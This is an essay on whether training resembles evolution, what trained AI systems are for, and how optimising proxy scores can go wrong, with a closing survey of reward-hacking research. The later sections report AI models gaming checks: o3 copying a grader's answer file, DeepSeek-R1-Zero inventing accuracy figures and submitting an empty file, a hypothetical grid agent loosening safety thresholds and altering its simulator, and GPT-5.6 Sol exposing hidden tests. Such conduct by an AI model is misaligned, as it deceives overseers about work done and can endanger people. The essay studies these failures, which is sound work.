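Quintin Pope thinks we can learn nothing useful about AI from human evolution, because evolution and AI development differ in the respects that matter. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he replies mainly to the idea that an AI system's abilities could suddenly leap ahead while its good behaviour failed to keep up. People who expect this "sharp left turn" often point out that human abilities grew enormously in very little evolutionary time.

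Pope explains the explosion by how animals learn. Each animal learns a great deal during its life, but most of this is lost when it dies, and only its genes go on to the next generation. If a brain makes two small adjustments per second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time selection takes to make one. Once people could teach their children, some of that learning survived. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

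He argues that developers would repeat this with AI only if they did three foolish things: built a learning system inside their training process without giving it any human objective, let it do billions of times as much learning as the outer process, and left it completely unsupervised. He compares evolution to a car company run by insane clowns who fit landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but manufacturers that don't fit landmines have nothing to learn from that.

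In another piece, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope applies this to ice cream. There was no ice cream when our tastes evolved, so selection couldn't penalise people for liking it. People who train an AI system can penalise it when it does something they don't want. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* agrees that training a model for a particular task is less like natural selection than like a breeder at work. (Gradient descent is the usual method of training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors.)

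Soares and Yudkowsky agree with Pope that training isn't much like evolution, but they draw the opposite lesson from it. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from their book's supplement, says that human love and friendship depended on conditions that training lacks, such as having to cooperate, compete and find mates in a band of hunter-gatherers. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that a trained system is even less likely than an evolved one to have kind motives.

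Pope's account of culture convincingly explains why human abilities grew so fast, and it is a good reason not to predict the speed of AI progress from human prehistory. It is less relevant to whether an agent adopts the criterion that shaped it. Beavers have no science or schools, but the goal of Wilsson's beavers stopped matching the criterion that shaped them as soon as he introduced a loudspeaker. Human culture enables people to invent such artificial stimuli themselves.

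The reply about ice cream has a similar limit. A trainer can penalise bad responses to things that come up in training, but not to things nobody has thought of yet.

Human evolution is a counterexample to the simple belief that selecting for something produces an agent that wants it. Both characters in *The Standard Analogy* reject this belief. One clear counterexample is enough to refute it, but not to show how often agents fail to want what they were selected for, or how bad the mismatch usually is.

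### Whether purposes pass down whole

One might infer that if human inventiveness is *for* reproduction, so is everything people do with it. This inference assumes that any product has the same purpose as whatever produced it. Philosophers would call this a claim that purposes are *transitive*, as "taller than" is. If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cat, then Ann is taller than Cat.

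If the rule held, every human project would be for reproduction, including chess clubs, monasteries and vasectomy clinics. A defender who accepts this and says that the clinic is simply very bad at its ultimate job must also accept a strange consequence. If a surgeon there were so incompetent that his patients went on having children, his botched operations would be the only part of the clinic's work that achieved its ultimate purpose.

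Purposes do sometimes pass down a chain. When an engineer orders rivets for a bridge, the rivets are for joining plates and also for the bridge. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, by Soares and Yudkowsky, helps explain why. An agent wants a terminal goal, such as fun, for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, such as making plastic, because it leads to something else. In a mind that works well, an instrumental goal lasts only as long as it is useful. If the engineer finds that bolts would make a better bridge, she stops ordering rivets.

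A taste for sweetness spread because it helped our ancestors to reproduce, but people don't treat it as a means to reproduction. Someone who learns that her drink contains no energy will still want it, and she may have bought it for that reason.

This suggests a more modest rule, that a purpose passes from a producer to a product as long as the producer uses it to decide what to make, keep or change. The engineer chooses rivets with the goal of having a bridge, so the rivets share that goal. The drinks company chooses its recipe to meet a design goal, so the sucralose is in the can to provide sweetness without calories. No one at the company judges the recipe by its effect on anyone's reproduction. Dennett's robot, which could join another robot's mission, shows how completely an agent can lose the purpose that explains its existence.

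The removal of a taste ten thousand years from now doesn't help explain why a chemist chose one sweetener over another this year. This holds even if natural selection is still in charge of us, only slowly, and will eventually remove tastes that do too much harm.

Abram Demski describes a looser kind of inheritance in a comment on the dialogue by Kumar, Petersen and Wentworth. On the usual evolutionary theory of meaning, a hammer is for hitting nails because people made it for that, and people can have purposes because natural selection made them that way. Demski is willing to accept that purposes pass down this chain, but he dislikes the assumption that it has to start with biology. Nobody has proved that all agency must come from biological evolution, and much about evolution on Earth, such as the details of the genetic code, looks accidental. He would like a more fundamental account of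 where purposes come from.

He even has a chain for Swampman, the accidental duplicate. If you ever met such an improbable creature, he suggests, you should conclude that you are in a philosopher's thought experiment. Swampman's purposes would then come from the philosophers who imagined him. This is partly a joke, but it illustrates how a chain can run through somebody's intentions without the creature having any ancestors. (Demski adds that this one would still lead back to evolution in the end, by way of the philosophers.)

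In his example, people give the hammer a particular purpose, hitting nails, but people get only the ability to have purposes from natural selection. The hammer can therefore owe its purpose to people, who owe that ability to selection, without being for reproduction. The same is true of Millikan's first screwdriver.

### From function to reasons

Even if reproduction were our function in the full biological sense, it wouldn't follow that we ought to pursue it. Another comment on that dialogue distinguishes how an engineer, a strategist and a preacher use "should". An engineer who says that a valve should open is describing how the mechanism works. A strategist who says that a rival should attack is predicting what the rival will do. A preacher who says that you should help the poor is telling you what is right. "People should reproduce" might be true in the engineer's sense, as a statement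 about what our organs do when healthy, without being true in the preacher's.

Scientific American's *Is the Meaning of Your Life to Make Babies?* argues that an evolutionary perspective is irrelevant to the moral worth of bringing up an adopted child, teaching or doing creative work. These things are worthwhile because of the good they do, even if they leave no copies of anyone's genes.

Some philosophers think that the origin of our values matters because it gives us a reason to distrust them. Michael Dale and Bradford Saad examine arguments of this kind in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (2024), where they discuss which values to give AI systems. They adapt an example from Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief may still be true by luck,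 but you no longer have any good reason to hold it.

In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection takes the place of the pill. Selection largely shaped our values, and it favoured those that helped people reproduce, whether or not they were morally right. So our values have no better support than the belief about baobabs.

The argument can be local or global. Dale and Saad report that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use a local version against egoism, but think it doesn't undermine concern for everyone's good. Sharon Street's version is global. She argues that knowing moral truths, if they exist independently of us, wouldn't have helped anyone reproduce, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had led us to them.

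Dale and Saad find global arguments the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject one clever argument than to give up most of what we believe about right and wrong. They stress that much depends on whether we can correct our values. For example, someone who learns that she is biased towards people who look like her can try to correct for it. The most ambitious debunkers reply that she would have to rely on other values to do so, and that selection has made those unreliable too.

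Street concludes that moral truths depend on us, and are whatever would result from applying a certain procedure to the attitudes that people actually have. Similarly, nobody worries that our history might have misled us about which fork to use, because our customs settle the matter. A liking for sweetness can't be mistaken either, since there is no fact about whether sweet things *really* taste nice. But a belief that a diet drink will keep you going on a long walk can be wrong, and the origin of our taste for sweetness is a good reason to suspect it.

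None of these arguments gives us a reason to adopt reproduction as our goal. They start from the premise that natural selection is a poor guide to what is right, so they hardly support pursuing what it rewards. Local versions seem most damaging to values that obviously helped our ancestors' genes, such as putting our own children far ahead of other people's. And if Street is right that moral truth depends on our attitudes, it depends on the attitudes of people who mostly want families, friends and good food, and who expect payment for donating sperm even though donating could spread their genes.

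## What a trained AI system is for

A company that wants a chatbot to answer questions usually begins by training a neural network to predict the next word in passages of human writing. The network is a very large set of simple calculations joined by numerical weights. A training program compares the network's prediction with the word that actually came next, then adjusts the weights to make that word more likely in that context. (Strictly, the network predicts tokens, which can also be parts of words or punctuation marks.) Nobody writes the network's internal parts or decides what each should do. The company later offers the result to the public as a source of answers, and a customer may use it for another purpose, such as writing a wedding speech.

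Because of this history, the chatbot has several possible purposes that would coincide in a hammer. The company plans for it to answer questions, the process that shaped its parts rewarded predicting text, and the customer wants it for another task. Under Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does, producing any false answers it gives would also be one of its purposes.

Philosophers have mostly reached this problem by studying meaning, asking whether anything inside a chatbot can represent dogs or governments, and not just words. To say when such a representation is wrong, they need an account of what the chatbot's parts are for.

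### What training kept the parts for

One account applies the selected-effect theory to training, so that an internal state is for doing whatever led training to keep it. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, argues against this account and names the philosopher Patrick Butlin as one of the account's defenders. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) develop the account for language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*.

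It isn't obvious that training is selection in the relevant sense, because it seems more like repeatedly adjusting one hen than breeding from the best of many. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that designers choose between versions of a network much as they do with other artifacts, and that on some leading theories learning can confer functions without selection. In a later post on the Brains Blog, they write that some states persist through training because they carry information that matters to success. These states are rather like the footpath that stays open because it is convenient.

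The 2023 paper distinguishes a model's *proximate* function, which is to predict the next token, from its *ultimate* functions, the broader goals it achieves by predicting tokens. If predicting text were its only function, a chatbot that put Paris in Spain would be wrong only about how the text continued. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that many chatbots also get the function of making true statements, from a later stage of training called fine-tuning. The method they describe has four steps:

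1. Developers choose prompts, including factual questions with only one true answer.
2. The model produces several responses to each prompt.
3. People rank the responses by norms such as truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness.
4. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and developers use its predictions as the score for training the first model further.

The rankings depend partly on whether the responses are true, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the chatbot acquires the function of producing true responses. It can have this function even if it is often wrong, just as a prey animal's alarm system can have the function of detecting predators even though most of its alarms are false.

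This conclusion is slightly hasty, because the people who rank the responses can reward only what they believe to be true. If most of them think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, fine-tuning will favour states that help to produce that answer. True answers and answers the raters believe usually coincide during training, as flies and small dark things do in the frog's pond, so the history of rewards doesn't obviously determine which of the two those states are for producing. The developers' instructions do determine this, since they specify truth, but then the account relies on what the developers intended.

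Fine-tuning may not always be necessary. Researchers trained a network only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, and it seems to have developed internal states that track the position on the board. Tracking the position helps the network predict which moves are legal, so on this account those states are for tracking the position.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a user's prompt can create a temporary function. In an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, a model received a few colour names with their numerical codes and then had to produce the codes for other colours. Its weights did not change, but Coelho Mollo and Millière still count this as learning because other researchers have argued that it is equivalent to a kind of virtual training. But if a user wants the code for cyan, it seems simpler to say that she is using the model to get that code.

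### Parts that no engineer understands

It is fairly easy to explain the purpose of the chatbot as a whole by what people intended it to do. It is harder to explain its parts this way, because the designers of a neural network may know almost nothing about a particular neuron, whereas the designer of a hair dryer knows what the fan does.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, tell a story about a bank that turns down a mortgage applicant, Lucie, after an AI program called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550. SmartCredit has ten layers of 128 neurons, with about 150,000 connections between them. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle, whose output begins with the number 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank can explain that programmers trained the network to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases, and that with different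 training data the same program might have ended up identifying people's favourite films. But it can't tell her what the number means, and nobody chose that neuron to do anything in particular.

According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of such opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. This fits Houkes and Vermaas's requirement of justified beliefs about what a thing can do. SmartCredit's programmers had such beliefs about the program, but not about Lucie's neuron.

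The conference paper argues that engineers' ignorance of the components doesn't matter. It defines an AI system's *deployment function* as whatever people design, deploy or use the system to do. A component has the function of doing F if doing F contributes to the system's deployment function. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, the chatbot's function is to answer them, whatever task it was trained on, and the function of each part is whatever it does to help the chatbot answer them.

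The paper uses ancient Roman concrete to show that a part can have a function even if the maker has no beliefs about that part. The concrete lasts unusually well in seawater, partly because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have known about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea, and the structures help it do so. The paper concludes that the minerals had the function of forming them.

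Deployment functions resemble Cummins's causal-role functions, except that people's intentions determine which of the system's abilities matter. For example, a bus timetable is for getting people to work, even if it also helps spread flu, because people intend only the first.

The concrete is a good answer to Hurshman, since its minerals do seem to have a function that no Roman knew about. It is weaker evidence against the training-history account. The Romans presumably kept using the recipe because harbours built with it lasted. If so, the minerals' resistance to fracture helps explain why more of the concrete was made, which would make it a selected effect too. The first batch is a better test because it had no successful predecessors. If its minerals already had the function of resisting fracture, that favours deployment functions, just as the first zipper favoured the inventor's intentions.

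The paper's main argument for preferring deployment functions is that they suit the people who study networks. Interpretability researchers try to learn what a network's internal parts represent and do, so they can predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build more useful systems. The paper calls these concerns largely ahistorical, since researchers usually care how a component contributes to the task people now use the model for. That seems right for much of their work, but less so for predicting failures.

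### A part that works and spoils the answer

Suppose a network has a component that tracks what people usually say. The question of how much of our brains we use comes up often in the network's training text, followed by "ten per cent", a popular myth, 80% of the time and "all of it" the other 20%. The network gives these answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 with the component, and 0.5 each without it.

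For simplicity, treat each answer as a single token. The usual error score is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gave to whatever actually came next. The average scores are:

- *Without the component:* −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.69.
- *With the component:* 0.8 × −ln(0.8) + 0.2 × −ln(0.2) ≈ 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50.

A lower score is better, so training favours the component. A company then deploys the network to answer factual questions. If the network picks its answers with the probabilities above, the component has raised the share of false answers to this question from 50% to 80%. The accounts classify the fault differently:

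| Account | Is the component doing its job? | Is the chatbot doing its job? |
|---|---|---|
| Training history, prediction only | Yes | Yes |
| Training history, with fine-tuning for truth | Depends on why the component survived | No |
| Intentions, on Hurshman's argument | Nobody's intentions give it one | No |
| Deployment functions | Depends on what else it does | No |

If only prediction counts, the network is working properly, and the company made a mistake by using a text predictor as a reference book. Fine-tuning makes the component harder to classify. Popular opinion is right about many things, so a component that tracks it could survive fine-tuning because it often helps produce true answers. When the component favours "ten per cent", it is misrepresenting the facts if its function is to carry information about them, but working perfectly if its function is to carry information about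 popular opinion.

The deployment account has a similar difficulty. If tracking popular opinion usually helps the chatbot answer correctly, then tracking it is the component's function, and the component performs that function even when the opinion is false. If the component instead affects only answers about popular myths, and always makes them worse, it contributes nothing to the chatbot's intended use. It therefore has no deployment function and can't malfunction, any more than an air bubble in concrete can. According to the conference paper, a component malfunctions when it fails to make its characteristic contribution, which covers a useful part that stops working but not one that was never useful.

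Whichever of these accounts is right, an engineer would presumably want to remove the harmful component. But if she removed it and then trained the network further on the same text, training would tend to produce something like it again, because it would still improve the predictions. She could learn this from what training rewards, but not from what the company wants the chatbot to do. So even if deployment functions are a better guide to what counts as a fault, the training history is sometimes a better guide to why the fault is there and whether it will come back.

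### Whose end the system serves

Cappelen and Dever also explore the idea that what an AI system's states mean depends partly on what the system is for. This raises the question of what kind of purpose a program could have. For SmartCredit, the candidates include its designers' purpose, its own survival, and a purpose that belongs to the bank and the program jointly.

The designers' purpose is the obvious choice, and it has the advantage of lasting through retraining. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, sorts AI systems by their "techno-function", the technical capability they are designed to have, such as predicting individuals' credit risk. Retraining changes a system's make-up, but for Ferrario it can remain the same system if it keeps its techno-function and still meets the same standards of trustworthiness to a compatible degree.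 The neuron that Lucie pointed to might do something different after SmartCredit's next round of training, but the program would still be for scoring credit.

Banks replace programs that they find useless and buy more copies of the ones they like, so SmartCredit could have a line of copies, as the contraceptive pill does. But a program can keep being copied without scoring accurately. If a bank earns a fee on every mortgage and sells the risk to somebody else, it may buy more copies of a program that approves too many people. On a selection theory, generous scoring could then become part of what the program is for, even if its designers wanted accuracy and nothing in the program represents its own survival.

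We can also treat the bank and SmartCredit as one system that decides who gets a mortgage, with the program's purpose coming from its part in that decision. This explains why a score of 550 matters to anyone, since by itself it is only a number on a screen. But the purpose then depends on whom we count as part of the system. Lucie also uses SmartCredit, in a sense, and she wants a house. The combined system has no single end if we include her, but leaving her out in effect treats the bank's end as the one that counts.

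Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, offers a way to accept several of these ends at once. Aristotle held that a natural thing has a source of change within itself, while an artifact, as an artifact, does not. An oak grows and reproduces by nature. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and the people who make and use it give it the end of being slept on. Fourie classes AI systems as artifacts because people impose ends on them through design, training and deployment.

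These ends can belong to different levels. Chips are the material for computing infrastructure, which is the material for a trained model, which is the material for a service that an institution runs. Fourie allows that the ends at different levels may agree, conflict or partly overlap. So we can say that the network is for predicting text and the service built from it is for answering questions, without deciding which is the real purpose. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly suggest that in newer systems that combine language models with memory, tools and code execution, different components might acquire content through different histories and roles.

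This seems the best description of the chatbot. It doesn't resolve the conflict in the brain example, but a theory of purpose doesn't need to. The company can decide it cares more about true answers than good predictions.

### Having a purpose and pursuing one

Fourie is mainly interested in instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off, which would help a system achieve almost any other goal. He explains them with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, in which something is necessary *if* a certain end is to be achieved. When a system pursues an imposed end over a long period in a particular environment, some conditions become necessary for success, and Fourie thinks this produces a robust tendency to seek them. Similar behaviour can arise by accident, when training, users' requests and the surrounding infrastructure interact in ways nobody planned.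 He concludes that we should expect to manage such tendencies rather than eliminate them.

The argument holds only if the system *pursues* its end, and a system can have an end imposed on it without pursuing that end. To cut wood, a saw must be made of something hard, but saws don't try to obtain steel. Similarly, a chatbot needs electricity to answer questions, so someone must supply it, but this doesn't imply that the chatbot will try to secure its own supply. To predict that, we would need evidence that it acts to bring about some result, and evidence of which result.

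A deployment function can't provide this evidence, because it can change while the system stays the same. Suppose the company stops selling its chatbot as a source of facts and starts selling it as an opponent in a bluffing game, where players have to spot plausible false answers. If the company changes only the advertisement, the network will give the same probabilities to the same words as before. Yet "ten per cent" is now a good answer, and a component that used to make the chatbot worse at its job now makes it better. Dennett's vending machine changed purpose in much the same way when it moved to Panama.

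The training history is more informative about behaviour because it explains why the weights are as they are. But it describes what worked in the situations that came up in training, and several different goals might have worked equally well there. Similarly, a taste for sweetness and a wish for energy would once have led people to the same fruit.

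## Whether a powerful optimiser given a proxy would pursue another target

A company that wants a helpful chatbot may train it on a proxy, such as a prediction of how highly people would rate each answer. People who worry that a much more capable system would pursue something its makers didn't want may have any of four claims in mind:

- *It takes the proxy too far.* The system searches for high ratings and finds answers, or states of the world, that its makers would reject. This requires ratings and helpfulness to come apart somewhere within the system's reach, and a search good enough to get there.
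- *It learned a different goal.* Training rewarded high ratings, but the system came out of it pursuing something else. This requires at least two goals that would have earned high ratings in training, and later situations in which they lead to different actions.
- *It looks past the proxy to its makers' fitness.* This requires the system to have its makers' reproductive success as a goal, which is more than knowing that natural selection produced them.
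- *Competition favours systems that spread.* Whatever their proxies, the systems that people copy most become the most common. This requires differences that later versions inherit and that affect how many copies people make. It is dangerous only if some of those differences are harmful and nobody removes them.

Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for the others.

### How far a score can mislead

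Suppose a program writes many possible replies to a customer and sends the one with the highest score. Each reply's score U is its true value V plus the scorer's error X. Suppose also that V and X are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Value and error vary equally and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it. A reply that scores 4 therefore has an expected true value of 2.

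Now suppose the scorer is worse, and its error has a standard deviation of 3. The variance of the error, which is the standard deviation squared, is 9. Variances of independent quantities add up, so this error behaves like the sum of nine separate errors of the original size. The score is then the sum of ten equally variable parts, only one of which is value. A reply that scores 4 has an expected value of 0.4, a tenth of its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which with means of 0 is:

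E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The left-hand side is the expected value of a reply that scores u. The rule also shows what happens when the program searches harder:

| Replies searched | Error's standard deviation | Typical top score | Expected value of that reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

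The company gets worse replies than the scores suggest, especially with the bad scorer, but searching harder still finds better ones. If all errors were like this, optimising the proxy too hard would be disappointing but not dangerous.

### When errors have heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution and much more common under a heavy-tailed one. Height has light tails, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, but wealth has heavy tails, and some people are ten thousand times as rich as the average person.

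Suppose value is normal as before, but the chance that the error exceeds any number x above 1 is 1/x². The average value of the replies that reach a given score is then roughly:

- 0.85 for replies that score at least 3
- 0.21 for replies that score at least 10
- 0.02 for replies that score at least 100

About one reply in 100 scores at least 10, because one error in 100 is that large. A reply could in principle score that high on its value alone, but we could read a trillion replies without finding one that good. So a very high score is nearly always the result of a huge error, and is almost no evidence of value. For a chatbot, the reply with such a score might be an odd string of characters that the scorer happens to rate absurdly high.

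Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. If error is independent of value and has sufficiently heavier tails than value, the expected value of what we select falls back to the average of all the options as the required score rises, which is no better than picking at random. But if the error is independent and has sufficiently light tails, and value has no upper limit, the expected value keeps rising.

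They also looked at the scores from two open-source reward models, networks that predict which answers people would prefer. The scores mostly appeared light-tailed, and a search for text with extremely high scores didn't find any. Light tails would be reassuring if error were independent of value, but Kwa and colleagues think it probably isn't. Suppose, adapting one of their examples, that a scorer judges very good and very bad replies perfectly but makes errors on mediocre ones. Even with light tails, a hard enough search will then nearly always select a mediocre reply, because only mediocre replies can score far above their value.

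Experiments show that things can also get worse. Human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to play the part of people's real preferences. Smaller models learned to predict its preferences, and the researchers then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly. The score from the large model rose at first and then fell. When the program picked the best of n answers, this formula fitted the results well:

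G = d(α − βd)

Here G is the gain in the large model's score, and d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the chatbot would have produced without selection (the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence). The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. The gain is greatest at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, so if the formula keeps holding, an optimiser that goes twice as far as the best stopping point loses everything it gained. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers and then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. They note that independent normal errors can't explain the fall.

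In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also consider the amount of preference data. Using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. When data is the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles log M, so the gain rises by about 41%. Developers who allow much more divergence than their data supports therefore risk making the answers worse. In both experiments, one model stood in for people, whose preferences are presumably less tidy.

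### From a wasted search to a disaster

Kwa and colleagues call their result "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" is a strong word, since the company in their heavy-tailed case ends up with average replies. A system causes a real catastrophe only if it leaves people much worse off than they would be without it.

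Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to establish when this would happen. They argue that the danger comes from competence. A robot whose joints move at random will probably fall over and lie there, but a very capable robot that maximises an arbitrary score would use its skill to bring about some arbitrary state of the world, and hardly any such states would suit people.

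Their example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The score improves, and a serious blackout becomes much more likely. Once somebody noticed this trick, the company could change the score to rule it out, but it would have to do the same for every other trick.

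Marklund and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a safe proxy must contain. In the simplest case, the limit is D/p bits, where D measures how much better than blind luck the result must be and p is the probability that a capable agent can reach any given outcome. If p is small, most of the good outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy has to cover many alternatives.

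Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, the makers want at least a 50% chance of a safe one, and p is one in a million. Then:

- D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.3 bits.
- The proxy must contain at least 2.3 / 0.000001 = 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes.

That is less data than a typical digital photograph contains. But Marklund and colleagues think that identifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem doesn't establish these figures, and how worried we should be depends heavily on them.

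The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, which is unrealistic because people who dislike one blackout will dislike the next. A second version allows groups of equally valuable outcomes, but the limit stays as high only if reaching *some* outcome in a group is no easier than reaching a particular one. Otherwise, the makers need less information.

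I think the result is a warning about very capable systems with fixed scores, not an estimate of how likely disaster is. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, even a proxy with very little information can do some good as long as the makers limit how hard the system optimises it.

### Direct and ultimate aims

In all these cases the system pursues exactly the target it has, but its makers wanted something else. De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *Technological Understanding*, usefully distinguish an artifact's *direct aim* from its *ultimate aim*. The direct aim is the specific thing the artifact does towards meeting a need, and the ultimate aim is the need itself, which exists independently of the artifact. For example, an MRI scanner's direct aim is to produce images of the inside of the body to a certain specification, and its ultimate aim is to let doctors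 examine patients without cutting them open.

The direct aim often only approximates the ultimate one, and designers usually settle for an approximation that is good enough in the circumstances. For example, a medical image can meet every specification and still fail to show a tumour. So a gap between the two aims isn't unique to AI, and it is usually harmless.

A scanner doesn't search for images that meet the specification, though. If an optimiser controlled the scanner and its score depended only on sharpness, it might find that a stored picture of another patient scores better than any scan it could make. That picture would achieve the direct aim, as the score defines it, but would be useless for the ultimate aim. The designers' approximation was good enough for the images an ordinary scanner produces, but not for everything a clever system could submit.

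For the same reason, it can be misleading to ask whether such a system has "another target". It still has its direct aim but has failed to achieve its makers' ultimate one, which can happen without the system acquiring a goal of its own.

### Goals that training leaves behind

A system trained on a perfect score could still learn a different goal, so this problem is separate from that of a flawed score. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced terms for this possibility. The *base objective* is the criterion that training uses to adjust a system. If the trained system is itself an optimiser, the criterion it searches by is its *learned objective*, which they call the "mesa-objective". Human evolution is the usual comparison, but experiments now test the possibility more directly.

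In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published a well-known early example of an agent pursuing a different goal from the intended one. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it had to reach a coin. During training the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent tended to ignore it and run to the end. It still jumped over obstacles well, so it hadn't lost its skill. Getting the coin and going to the end had always earned the same reward, so nothing in the training favoured the goal the researchers intended.

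The agent may have had only a habit of running to the right, not a goal in Hubinger's sense. A habit is enough to prevent the designers from getting the behaviour they wanted, but it is less worrying than a goal, because an agent with a goal will look for another route when something blocks the usual one.

### What recent experiments found

Most recent evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting the way people measure success instead of doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on jobs such as searching logs and building data pipelines. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks. The tasks had honest solutions but also offered shortcuts, and the instructions didn't mention cheating or scoring.

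One task was to find certain entries in a large log file, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the grader's list of answers and copied it in two steps. On another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that would check its work and noticed that the program never opened the submitted model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file.

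Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but cheated in only 0.6% of cases. The main difference is that R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. But the two models' later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman treats the comparison as strong evidence of an association, not proof that reinforcement learning caused the cheating.

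*Countdown-Code* (2026) followed the same models through training, which gives better evidence about cause. It reports that one model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4% before training to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and another's rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. In the training environment, models cheated by overriding the program that checked their answers. On a separate set of coding problems, they instead wrote code that merely reproduced the answers to the tests they could see. The researchers infer that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit proxies rather than one particular trick.

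Further training doesn't necessarily help. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted some simple grid-based games, designed in 2017 to study AI safety, for language models. Reinforcement learning didn't correct the models' failures. We would expect this if the training rewards the faulty proxy, because a model that exploits the proxy then scores well.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five more recent models on text-based games. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced hacking but didn't end it, and most models hacked more as the games got harder. Models that could remember earlier games tended to keep hacking once they had started.

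All these rates depend on the tasks and how much opportunity each gives a model to cheat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI evaluation, warns against pooling such rates or using comparisons between models to infer that larger models cheat more.

Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol's interim submissions contained code that exposed a hidden set of tests. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts:

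| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, but it thinks that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this changed none of its conclusions.)

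### What cheating reveals about goals

These experiments clearly support the claim that capable systems exploit proxies, but they are less direct evidence of what goals those systems learn. A model that copies the grader's answers may be pursuing a high score, in which case it is over-optimising the proxy. Or training may have given it a different aim, such as finishing the task as quickly as it can.

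Thaman's results slightly support the second explanation. He was testing the models, not training them, so cheating couldn't bring any further reward, and nobody had told them to seek a high score. o3's tendency to copy the list must therefore have come from its earlier training. When Thaman removed its access to the answer file, o3 solved the log task honestly, which suggests that it took the easiest route to a finished task rather than favouring cheating in itself. Closing loopholes of this kind reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points (a relative reduction of 87.7%), which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models did no worse at the tasks.

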